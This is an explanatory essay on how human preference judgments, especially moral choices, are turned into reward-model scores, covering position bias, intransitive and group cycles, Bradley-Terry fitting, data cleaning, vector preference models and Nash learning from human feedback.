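All the measurements so far come from judgments about things such as chatbots, summaries and images. There seems to be no comparable estimate for moral choices, even though researchers usually take precautions against the bias. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a website to ask 2.3 million people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They randomized which outcome appeared on the left to avoid any bias from handedness. Their analysis assumes that the order of the two outcomes doesn't affect people's answers, and they note that their design allows a partial test of this assumption.

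With so many respondents, even a tiny average bias would show up in the share of left-hand choices. Phone users are a separate case because they saw one outcome by default and had to switch to see the other. Some may have accepted the default without much thought, as with the preselected button in the image task.

Awad and colleagues found that people were 6 percentage points more likely to let a car stay on course than to make it swerve. Either outcome could appear on either side, so this isn't position bias. It may reflect a moral view about action and inaction, which a reward model should learn.

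The kidney studies also randomised or balanced the patients' sides, but their main results don't include a left-right effect. Randomisation keeps a preference for one side from skewing the average choice for each pair, but that preference can still distort the measures of how consistent each person was. If Lena always picks the left-hand patient in a close pair and the sides vary at random, she will seem to change her mind about as often as someone choosing by coin toss. Some of the instability on controversial pairs could therefore be position bias.

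The second study by Boerstler and colleagues may already contain the data to check this, because each participant saw the same controversial pairs up to 20 times. If the researchers recorded which side each patient was on, they could compare how often a person chose the same patient on the left and on the right. Someone who wavers for other reasons should choose that patient about equally often on either side, while Lena would do so only when the patient is on the left. The easy pairs would help little, because a modest bias would barely affect the choices people make in them.

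## What does a single reward scale lose or distort?

Balancing the order of the options keeps position bias from favouring either one, but a reward model still gives each option a single score. The fitting procedure produces these scores even when people's choices don't fit on one scale, and the scores can then look as precise as any others while misrepresenting what people prefer.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

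Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. If developers collect 100 comparisons of each pair at these rates, every option wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data gives all three options the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair. Its predictions are no better than chance, although anyone who knew the percentages could predict 70% of the choices correctly.

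Now suppose the developers collect only 10 comparisons of A and C. In the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A wins 70 times against B and 3 times against C, or 73 times in total. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, so if we call that gap g,

$$100\,\sigma(g) + 10\,\sigma(2g) = 73$$

The fitted gap between adjacent scores is about 0.63. The model ranks A over B over C and predicts that people will choose A over C 78% of the time, but they chose A only 30% of the time. The 10 comparisons of A and C have little influence on the fit because there are 200 comparisons of the other pairs.

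The ranking depends entirely on which pair the developers neglect.

| Pair with only 10 comparisons | Fitted ranking | Prediction for that pair | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A, 78% | C, 70% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B, 78% | A, 70% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C, 78% | B, 70% |

Developers could easily produce such counts by accident. If a chatbot gives answer B ten times as often as A or C, and the developers compare random pairs of different answers, they will compare A with B ten times as often as with C. The fit will then rank A first. With the training penalty λ at 0.5, A's lead of 1.26 over C multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving A rather than C by about 12, even though people prefer C to A.

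Training then makes A more common. If A becomes the most common answer and the developers fit a new model to fresh comparisons, raters will rarely compare B with C, so C will come first. Once C is common, the next model will put B first, and the one after that will put A first again. Each round of training would promote whichever answer beats the most common one, so the ranking would never settle.

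Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, study the Elo system from chess, which estimates Bradley-Terry scores by adjusting them after every game. They prove that if no set of scores reproduces the true winning percentages, there are always at least two ways of choosing pairs that lead to different scores. For example, comparing only A with B and B with C gives scores that match both percentages exactly and imply that A beats C 84% of the time, while comparing only B with C and C with A puts A last.

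Hamilton and colleagues also prove that any fixed way of choosing pairs leads to exactly one best set of scores, as long as the comparisons connect all the options. The fit therefore never fails in a way that would alert a developer, who has to check the predictions against the choices, pair by pair, to notice the problem.

### The circular part of people's choices

Any set of choice percentages can be split into a part that scores can represent and a part that they can't. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that people choose A over B. If scores reproduce the choices exactly, $\ell_{AB}$ is A's score minus B's, so the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons add up to zero. For three options, this means $\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$.

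Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the reverse also holds: if the log-odds add up to zero around every circle of compared options, there is a set of scores that fits them exactly. For three options compared equally often, the circular part is the average around the circle:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA})$$

Subtracting c from each of the three log-odds leaves numbers that a single reward scale can represent as differences between scores. In the 70% cycle, all three log-odds are 0.85, so c is also 0.85, the remaining differences are zero, and all three options get the same score.

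Choices can have a large circular part even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. For example, if people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, the majority preferences still give the ranking A, B, C.

| Choice | Observed | Log-odds | Score part | Circular part | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 68% |
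| B over C | 90% | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 68% |
| C over A | 40% | −0.41 | −1.74 | 1.33 | 18% |

The fitted model gets the order right but every percentage badly wrong. It predicts fairly close splits for two near-unanimous choices and a lopsided split for a fairly close one. The score part alone would predict 70%, 70% and 15%, which is close to the Bradley-Terry fit but not identical. Xing shows that the two agree closely when the log-odds are small. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds that we can read the fit as an estimate of the score part if the data include every pair equally often. Otherwise, as with the neglected pair, the scores absorb some of the circular part.

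Dropping the circular part can even reverse a ranking that the majority supports in every pair. Xing gives an example in which A is the best option and C the worst. With percentages close to his, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times, B wins 128 times and C wins 52 times. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their total wins. It therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B, because B beats C more often than A does.

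Xing attributes such patterns to people noticing some differences more easily than others. In his model, the log-odds equal the real difference in value multiplied by the attention people give it. Suppose answer C has a serious mistake that is easy to notice next to B, which has the same layout, but not next to A, which has a different one. B will then beat C more decisively than A does, even if A is the best answer. A nearly even split can mean that two answers are about equally good or that most people missed what separates them. A developer can't determine which is true from the choices alone, however many they collect.

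A circular part can also have other causes. Xu and colleagues model it as a mixture of personal rankings that differ from the group's, position bias, and random noise. Their model doesn't include people whose own preferences are circular, though it may not need to if such people are rare. A developer who finds a large circular part therefore knows that one scale fits the data poorly, but not which cause is responsible.

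### Why changing rankings don't vindicate Bradley-Terry

The test of moral preferences in 28 people favoured a random utility model, in which rankings are transitive but change. Such a model can fit people's choices perfectly even when Bradley-Terry fits them badly, so the result doesn't necessarily support the use of reward scores.

In a hypothetical case, annotators rank three kidney patients, K, L and M. K and L are identical except that K has waited a week longer, while M is much younger and has waited less. Half of the annotators prioritize the young and rank the patients M, K, L. The other half prioritize waiting time and rank them K, L, M. Every annotator's ranking is transitive, so a random utility model can represent their choices.

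| Choice | Observed | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| K over L | 100% | 82% |
| K over M | 50% | 68% |
| M over L | 50% | 68% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model scores M halfway between K and L. It therefore predicts that clear majorities will prefer K to M and M to L, although people are evenly divided on both pairs. On the fitted scale, one extra week of waiting appears to move a patient from well below M to well above M.

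The economist Gérard Debreu made essentially this objection in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Bradley-Terry assumes that the random parts of people's valuations are independent. But anyone who values K unusually highly will also value L unusually highly, because the patients are nearly the same. Those variations cancel out when people compare K with L, so even a tiny difference between the two decides the choice.

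Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a milder form of this effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that had a winner, but the two models' results against other chatbots implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

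Across the whole dataset, votes between two versions of the same chatbot were more one-sided than Bradley-Terry predicts, as if the gap between their scores were 37% larger. A gap that much larger turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The figure was 26% for different sizes of the same generation and 12% for other chatbots from the same company. The 37% figure is the least certain, because it falls to 21% when the researchers include ties. A smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed in the same direction.

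Similar answers explain at least part of the pattern. In the 2025 votes, the more similarly two chatbots worded their answers, the more decisive the votes between them were. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that voters may differ in how much they like features that related chatbots share. That would produce the same result, as it does with K and L. The data can't separate the two explanations.

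The effect hardly changes the chatbots' order on the leaderboard. It matters more in RLHF, where the size of a gap has consequences. Reward models often learn from a mix of answer pairs from the same chatbot, which tend to be similar, and pairs from different chatbots. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the same distortion might occur there. However, a leaderboard scores a chatbot across many prompts, while a reward model scores a single answer to a single prompt.

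Independence isn't enough to guarantee a scale either. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with a famous set of dice:

- Die A has four 4s and two 0s.
- Die B has six 3s.
- Die C has two 6s and four 2s.
- Die D has three 5s and three 1s.

Rolling all four dice always produces a transitive ranking, and the rolls are independent. Yet A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time, because some dice vary much more than others. Makhijani and Ugander prove that if the random parts are independent and have the same distribution, choices must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Bradley-Terry requires both conditions and a particular shape for the distribution.

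Moral comparisons could easily violate the condition of equal distributions. For example, people's views of an answer that takes a firm side on euthanasia will probably vary more than their views of one that lists the main considerations. Evidence that each person has some ranking at every moment doesn't show whether these further conditions hold.

### Group cycles

Ordinary differences in priorities are enough to create a group cycle. Suppose Ruth decides by waiting time, Tomas by years of life gained, and Aisha by number of dependents.

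| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Ruth ranks the patients A, B, C. Tomas ranks them B, C, A, and Aisha ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model trained on equal numbers of their comparisons gives all three patients the same score, although no annotator considers any two patients equal.

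Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) count a reward model as capturing a group's preferences if, for every pair, it gives the higher score to the option that most people prefer. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, they prove that, assuming no exact ties, a reward model can do this if and only if the majority preferences contain no group cycle.

No set of scores can match a group cycle, for the same reason that none could match Omar's. If there is no cycle, one option must beat all the others. Otherwise, every option would lose to another, and moving from each option to one that beats it would eventually bring us back to an option we had already visited, which would make a cycle. We can give the unbeaten option the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest to get scores that agree with every majority.

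Checking sets of three options is enough to detect cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle until only three options are left.

The theorem is about whether suitable scores exist, but standard training may not find them. In Xing's example, the majorities form no cycle and scores in the order A, B, C would match them all, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A. The definition also ignores the size of the majorities. The example of patients K, L and M suggests why size matters, since a model can have an acceptable order and still predict lopsided votes where people are evenly split.

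### Do cycles become inevitable with more answers?

Liu and colleagues also show that group cycles become more likely as the number of possible answers grows. With three answers, about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. With at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers increases.

The simplest version assumes that each annotator is equally likely to have any ranking. With three annotators and three answers, a cycle occurs only if the rankings follow the same pattern as those of Ruth, Tomas and Aisha. The first annotator can have any of the six possible rankings. Two of the six then fit the pattern for the second annotator, and only one fits for the third, so the probability of a cycle is 2/6 × 1/6, or about 5.6%.

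We can split 300 answers into 100 separate sets of three. Each set has a 94.4% chance of containing no cycle, so the chance that all 100 are free of cycles is 0.944¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The chance that there are no cycles anywhere among the 300 answers is lower still, because they also contain millions of other sets of three.

This calculation unrealistically assumes that no answer is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the result for the more general Luce model. In this model, each answer has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the answers by repeatedly drawing one from those that remain, with probability proportional to its weight. The weights can differ, as long as they stay within fixed limits as the number of answers grows.

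However, the Luce model makes the result much less damaging for reward models than it first appears. Under this model, an annotator ranks answer i above answer j with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

where the λs are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. If the weights differ, the whole population of annotators has no cycle at all, and one score per answer describes its pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of annotators, whose majority on a close pair can easily differ from the population's.

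If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of a cycle among three annotators falls from 5.6% to about 1.1%, and it approaches zero as the number of annotators grows. When a cycle appears, a reward model that fails to reproduce it is probably closer to the population's view than the three votes are, so a developer would want this result even though it is a failure under the theorem.

The number of answers also matters in practice, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few. A chatbot can produce vastly more, but many differ only slightly, and a cycle among near-copies does little harm. A cycle among the worst answers also matters less than one among the best. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each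 pair would rank that fourth answer first.

The theorem on increasing numbers of answers therefore doesn't establish that group cycles are common in human preferences. Disagreements like the one between Ruth, Tomas and Aisha are a stronger reason to expect some. The Luce model doesn't allow for groups of people who consistently follow different values, and recruiting more annotators like these three would not remove their cycle. The extreme differences between people in the 28-person study make such cycles a realistic possibility for moral questions, but only data can show how often they occur.

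### When a single scale helps

Averaging helps when the inconsistencies are accidental. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model describes an annotator perfectly and three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the annotator judges each pair once, the answers form a cycle 13% of the time by chance alone, and a model that reproduced those cycles would be learning noise.

Real annotators seem to be at least this noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% agreement. If each judgment has the same chance of departing from the person's usual view, that chance is 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that rate, a person with a consistent ranking would give circular answers 16% of the time.

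A scale reduces this noise by combining repeated judgments of the same pair. Nine independent answers, each with a 20% chance of error, produce a wrong majority only about 2% of the time. A scale also uses indirect evidence. If A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, the scale ranks A above C even if one stray answer favors C.

Some developers remove inconsistencies before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that looks for cycles and near ties in preference data. If comparisons form a cycle that conflicts with a reward model based on human-checked labels, the pipeline corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible for careless answers, but for a group like Ruth, Tomas and Aisha, it would overrule somebody's considered view because that view doesn't fit the scale.

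### How often do cycles occur in preference data?

Most datasets can't be used to answer this question. If every prompt has only two answers, there is no set of three to test for a cycle. Datasets with more answers per prompt often derive the comparisons from a single ranking, which can't contain a cycle. InstructGPT's annotators, for instance, ranked whole lists of answers.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Much of the data comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where users' votes determine the labels. A comment counts as better than an earlier one if it has a higher score. Because each comment has a single score, these comparisons can't form a cycle, even if individual voters' preferences do.

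Researchers sometimes have to create cycles to study them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds them from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four rated answers per prompt. It takes three of the answers and uses a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, to decide each pair. These cycles are useful for testing a training method, but they aren't evidence of how often people's choices are circular.

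AI judges are easier to test, because a researcher can ask them to compare all three pairs. Jahan and colleagues did this with three judges, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) did it with two others on UltraFeedback.

| Judge | Rate of intransitive judgments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
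| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

These are all older models, and their rates are hard to compare with those for people. Jahan and colleagues treat a set of three as untestable if the same answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third can't then create a cycle. If their rates leave out every set in which the first two comparisons rule out a cycle, a judge who answered at random would produce cycles in 50% of the remaining sets, compared with 25% of all sets. On that reading, and with answers in random order, their three rates correspond to cycles in about 2% to 6% of all sets.

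An error rate of about 6% per comparison would be enough to produce the highest of those figures. Jahan and colleagues asked each judge three times and took the majority verdict, which should remove most random variation but not a consistent bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges with more cycles were more sensitive to order, so position bias may account for some of the cycles, although we can't be confident of this from only three judges.

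The closest available figure to a rate of intransitivity in people's comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots and found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was circular. The average was 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true and any circularity was due to chance. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

The excess is probably real but small, and it needn't come from anyone's circular preferences. The votes combine many people and many prompts, and either kind of mixing can create a circular part. Unusually decisive votes between related chatbots could also contribute, because they keep the log-odds from adding up to zero.

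Other analyses of Chatbot Arena also find that outright cycles have little effect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) examines 33,000 conversations with 20 chatbots and finds a cycle among three of the lower-ranked ones. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beats every other chatbot in a selected group, although the votes violate stronger forms of transitivity. Bakshi and colleagues find that models able to represent cycles predict new votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry.

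All of these results concern whole chatbots, whose win rates are averages over thousands of questions. Comparisons among three answers to one moral question could show a very different pattern. A chatbot that is franker than its rivals may win on some questions and lose on others, and averaging those results would hide any cycle among frank, gentle and neutral answers to a particular question.

Moral choices can be far more circular than the Arena votes. When Voorhoeve and colleagues asked people which group of patients to treat, majority preferences among groups A, B and C formed a cycle. By Xing's measure, with equal weight on each pair, about 92% of the variation in the log-odds is circular. A Bradley-Terry model would score the three groups almost equally, with C slightly ahead of A and A slightly ahead of B. The researchers chose those groups to provoke a cycle, so the 92% figure shows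 how much a single scale can miss in an unfavourable case, not how often such cases occur in training data.

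## Can the collection of judgments or the training be changed to cope?

Chance errors, position bias, disagreement and truly circular preferences can all make people's choices circular, but each calls for a different remedy. Developers can tell these causes apart most easily if they plan for it when they collect the judgments. New training methods can represent cycles, but they will reproduce a cycle caused by a mistake as readily as one that a person would defend.

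### Comparisons that expose their own errors

Suppose people compare patients A, B and C in pairs, then repeat the comparisons later with the sides swapped. In the first round, A appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A.

| Person | First round | Second round, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who has a ranking | A over B, B over C, A over C | The same |
| Omar, who has a real cycle | A over B, B over C, C over A | The same |
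| Someone who always picks the left | A over B, B over C, C over A | B over A, C over B, A over C |

After one round, Omar and the person who always picks the left option have given the same answers. In the second round, with the sides swapped, Omar repeats his cycle while the other person reverses it. Someone who answers at random would give two unrelated patterns. The design takes six judgments per person for three options, so a developer would probably use it on a sample of the data.

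The comparisons must also include all three pairs in a set of three answers. Six comparisons cover four such sets if they include every pair of four answers to one prompt, but none if they are spread over six prompts with two answers each.

Shuffling the cases for each annotator prevents one sequence from shaping all the data. Recording each annotator's sequence also helps, because an even split on diverting a trolley may combine opposite majorities from annotators who saw the cases in different orders.

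An "undecided" button separates indifference from weak preference, as long as the developer uses the undecided answers. Suppose 40 people choose A, 20 choose B and 40 are undecided. If the developer drops the undecided answers, A wins 67% of the time and leads by 0.69 in Bradley-Terry scores. If each undecided answer counts as half a win for both options, A wins 60% and leads by 0.41. However, annotators may use the button to skip informative close calls.

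All of this is easy to do with AI judges. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open language models every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random letters as labels. This balancing did not make the models' choices consistent. Even within a single wording and order, every model violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain.

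Their model also includes a simple correction for careless answers. With probability α the judge tosses a coin, and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

When 5% of annotators always click left and each option is randomly placed on the left or right, an ordinary fit shrinks a true gap of 5 to 3.43. Setting α to 0.05 recovers the true gap. Easy pairs give the best estimate of α, because most surprising answers to them are accidents.

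### Letting people reconsider

Developers could also ask people to resolve their own inconsistencies. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them again. Each person's inconsistency score for a round, from 0 to 25, was the sum of the differences between their ratings of the two cases in each pair. In the first round, people rated 62% of the pairs inconsistently.

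In the second round, some people saw the cases on separate screens again, and some saw each pair on one screen. The rest also saw each pair on one screen, but were first shown their original answers and asked whether these were consistent.

| Second round | Score before | Score after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
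| One screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| One screen after the prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together helped significantly more than seeing them separately. The prompt's extra effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and it looks smaller still on other measures. The table shows the average of each person's percentage reduction, but the groups' average scores fell by 28%, 42% and 46%. The prompt also didn't increase the share of pairs that people fully resolved.

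Across all three groups, 30% of inconsistent pairs stayed just as inconsistent and 7% became more so. People who acknowledged an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it in place, and others reduced inconsistencies they had never acknowledged.

A lower inconsistency score doesn't mean the judgments are better. Someone who accepts one case and rejects its equivalent can become consistent by accepting both or rejecting both, and the score is the same either way. Joint evaluation can also change which verdict prevails, as it did for direct and indirect killings. A developer who uses it should keep the original answers and check for changes in the average verdict as well as in the inconsistency.

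The study used pairs of ratings, so it is only indirect evidence that showing someone like Ines her three circular choices together would lead her to revise one.

### Correcting the labels and keeping one scale

Developers can no longer question the people who supplied most preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows how much a developer can gain by cleaning such data and then fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

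The project started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Over eight rounds, the developers searched for comparisons like those their reward model got wrong and labelled these next. The second stage used no human annotators. The developers kept existing labels that matched the reward model's preference and had language models judge the remaining pairs again. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels. The final dataset had 26 million comparisons.

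The largest model trained on the cleaned comparisons, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. An experimental version also learned from discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, and averaged 88.6%. Adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set.

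Most of the benefit came from better human judgments. In one test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In another, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, and those who also had written guidance for each comparison, a search engine and other tools added 3.2.

Many of these benchmarks have answers that are correct or incorrect, so a label that conflicts with a good reward model is probably a mistake. On a moral question, such a label may instead express a minority view. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, and a filter removes half of the minority's labels. A's share of the remaining labels rises to 75%, and its lead in Bradley-Terry scores rises from 0.41 to 1.10. With the training penalty λ at 0.5, the larger lead multiplies the odds of A over B by 9 instead of 2.25.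 The pipeline already records how controversial each comparison is, to keep the data varied and guide the annotators. A developer could use the same record to exempt contested moral questions from automatic correction.

### Giving each option a vector

If people stand by a cycle, no amount of cleaning will make it fit one score per option. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each option a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, option i has two coordinates, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the log-odds that people choose i over j are

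$$s(i,j) = x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

Swapping the options gives $x_j y_i - y_j x_i$, which is the same number with the opposite sign, so antisymmetry is built in, as in Bradley-Terry.

Rock, paper, scissors shows how the formula produces a cycle. Place three options at equal distances around a circle of radius 1:

- A is at (1, 0).
- B is at (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is at (−0.5, −0.87).

For A over B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. For B over C, it gives (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and for C over A it also gives 0.87. Log-odds of 0.87 correspond to a probability of 70%, so three points on a circle reproduce the 70% cycle, whereas Bradley-Terry can only give the three options equal scores. In general, an option beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

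Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every option has a y-coordinate of 1, so the formula becomes $x_i - x_j$, the difference between two scores. For longer vectors, which consist of several pairs of coordinates, the model applies the formula to each pair, weights the results according to the prompt, and adds them. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can reproduce any table of pairwise preferences.

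An older way to represent cycles is to have a language model read both answers together and predict the winner. Comparing every pair among 100 answers this way takes 4,950 readings, while the vector model takes 100 because it reads each answer once. Reading answers together also lets their order affect the prediction, as Kirin found with his network.

### Were the cycles human?

Zhang and colleagues' model predicted the comparisons in four sets of cycles with 100% accuracy, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry. Any ranking gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could have scored at most 67%. But the researchers built these cycles themselves from UltraFeedback ratings, so the test shows only that the model can learn cycles.

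On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the vector model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9% when both started from a 2-billion-parameter language model. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Each test item compares only two answers, so these gains can't come from handling cycles among three. They may come from the vector model's extra flexibility.

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a chatbot and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with a fixed set. After three rounds of training, the chatbot trained with the vector model had the higher raw win rate in all four comparisons, but it also gave longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. Once the benchmark corrected for length, the chatbot trained with the Bradley-Terry model had the higher win rate in all four.

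A flexible model can also learn noise. With three options, a model that gives each option two coordinates can reproduce any three percentages exactly, including accidental ones. Suppose people are evenly split on all three pairs and ten people judge each pair. The circular part of the log-odds should be zero, but chance will typically move it about 0.37 from zero, as if people followed a cycle 59% of the time. With 100 judgments per pair, the typical error falls to about 0.12, or 53%. With only one judgment per pair, a neural network has to combine evidence from similar prompts, and a developer should check whether the cycles it learns predict new judgments. Bakshi and colleagues found that in Chatbot Arena, models that allow cycles hardly predicted new judgments better than Bradley-Terry did.

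### Separating the ranking from the cycle

In two dimensions, the vector model cannot represent an answer that beats three others when those three form a cycle. The three must surround the centre of the circle, because each lies less than half a turn from the next. A fourth answer could beat them all only if they lay within the same half-turn, which is impossible. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves more generally that, however long the vectors are, there is some cycle in which no answer can beat every member.

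The proposed remedy is to give each answer an ordinary score r as well as a vector, and add the two parts:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic part}$$

In the example above, the cyclic part is never larger than 1. If the best answer scores 2 and the others score 0, it leads each of them by at least 1 even after the cyclic part is included, so it wins at least 73% of the time. The other three can still form their cycle.

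The researchers tested this on sets of four UltraFeedback answers, again with constructed cycles. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, as the models learned to recognise the best answer but still performed at chance on comparisons within the cycle. It then rose towards 100%. The combined model passed the first stage sooner than the vector model and ended with higher accuracy.

On RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of several answers, the gains were small.

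| Preference model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vectors only, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus vectors, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The vector model barely outperforms Bradley-Terry at the smaller size and does not outperform it at the larger one. The paper emphasises the combined model's results on questions with several equally good answers, where the larger version scored 74.5% and its rivals 73.5%. All the reported percentages for this category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead is one question.

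The separation between the ranking and the cyclic part is also imperfect. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged (0.13, −0.51), and the researchers acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how circular people's preferences are.

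### Training against a rival

A model that compares pairs of answers predicts which one people will prefer, but it doesn't give each answer a fixed score that a chatbot can be trained to maximise, because the score depends on the rival answer. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two language models, each trained to write answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time.

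For the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each of the three answers one third of the time. A chatbot that always gave A would lose 70% of comparisons to one that always gave C. When the majorities differ in size, each answer's probability is proportional to the majority's margin in the comparison between the other two.

The health-care groups studied by Voorhoeve and colleagues are an example from human moral judgments. 58% of people preferred A to B, 54% preferred B to C, and 58% preferred C to A, if we count everyone who did not prefer A to C as preferring C. The Nash solution then recommends A 20% of the time, and B and C 40% each. But the researchers argued that this cycle came from people overlooking how much each patient would gain. If they are right, Nash learning would use a lottery based on an oversight to decide who gets treated, when clearer questions might have removed the cycle.

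Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties and the penalty for drifting from the starting model approaches zero, the Nash solution randomises exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority. They present this as a way to preserve minority views, but it does so only when the leading answers form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the Nash solution gives that answer every time, and the other 49% have no influence.

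They also prove that, under the Luce model and with a fixed number of annotators, an answer that beats all others becomes rare as the number of answers grows. Like their result on cycles, this one has the weakness that it depends on having few annotators. With enough of them, the solution would be a single answer, not a random choice among several.

When the solution does randomise, two people with the same moral question can get opposite verdicts. That may be acceptable when allocating a kidney, where a lottery between patients with equal claims is a familiar way to be fair. It is harder to defend when a chatbot advises people about euthanasia, unless it also tells them that opinion is divided. Using a single scale doesn't avoid the problem. If the reward model scores three answers equally, training leaves the chatbot's original probabilities among them unchanged, so it still picks at random,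 in proportions that nobody chose.

Nash learning does correct one fault of the single scale. When preferences form a cycle, the single scale's ranking depends on which pair developers compared least often. The Nash solution depends on the percentage of judgments that favour each answer in a pair, so fewer comparisons of one pair make it less precise but don't systematically favour any answer.

### Moving from one answer to a better one

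Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, replace the game with a series of revisions. Starting from the current answer, the chatbot draws a new one with probability proportional to the original language model's probability of giving it, multiplied by $e^{U}$, where U measures how strongly people prefer the new answer to the current one. As this step is repeated, the probability of each answer eventually settles to a fixed value.

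In the 70% cycle, if U is the log-odds and the original model gives each answer equally often, B is followed by A with probability 62%, by B again with probability 27%, and by C with probability 11%. In the long run, each answer appears a third of the time, as in the Nash solution.

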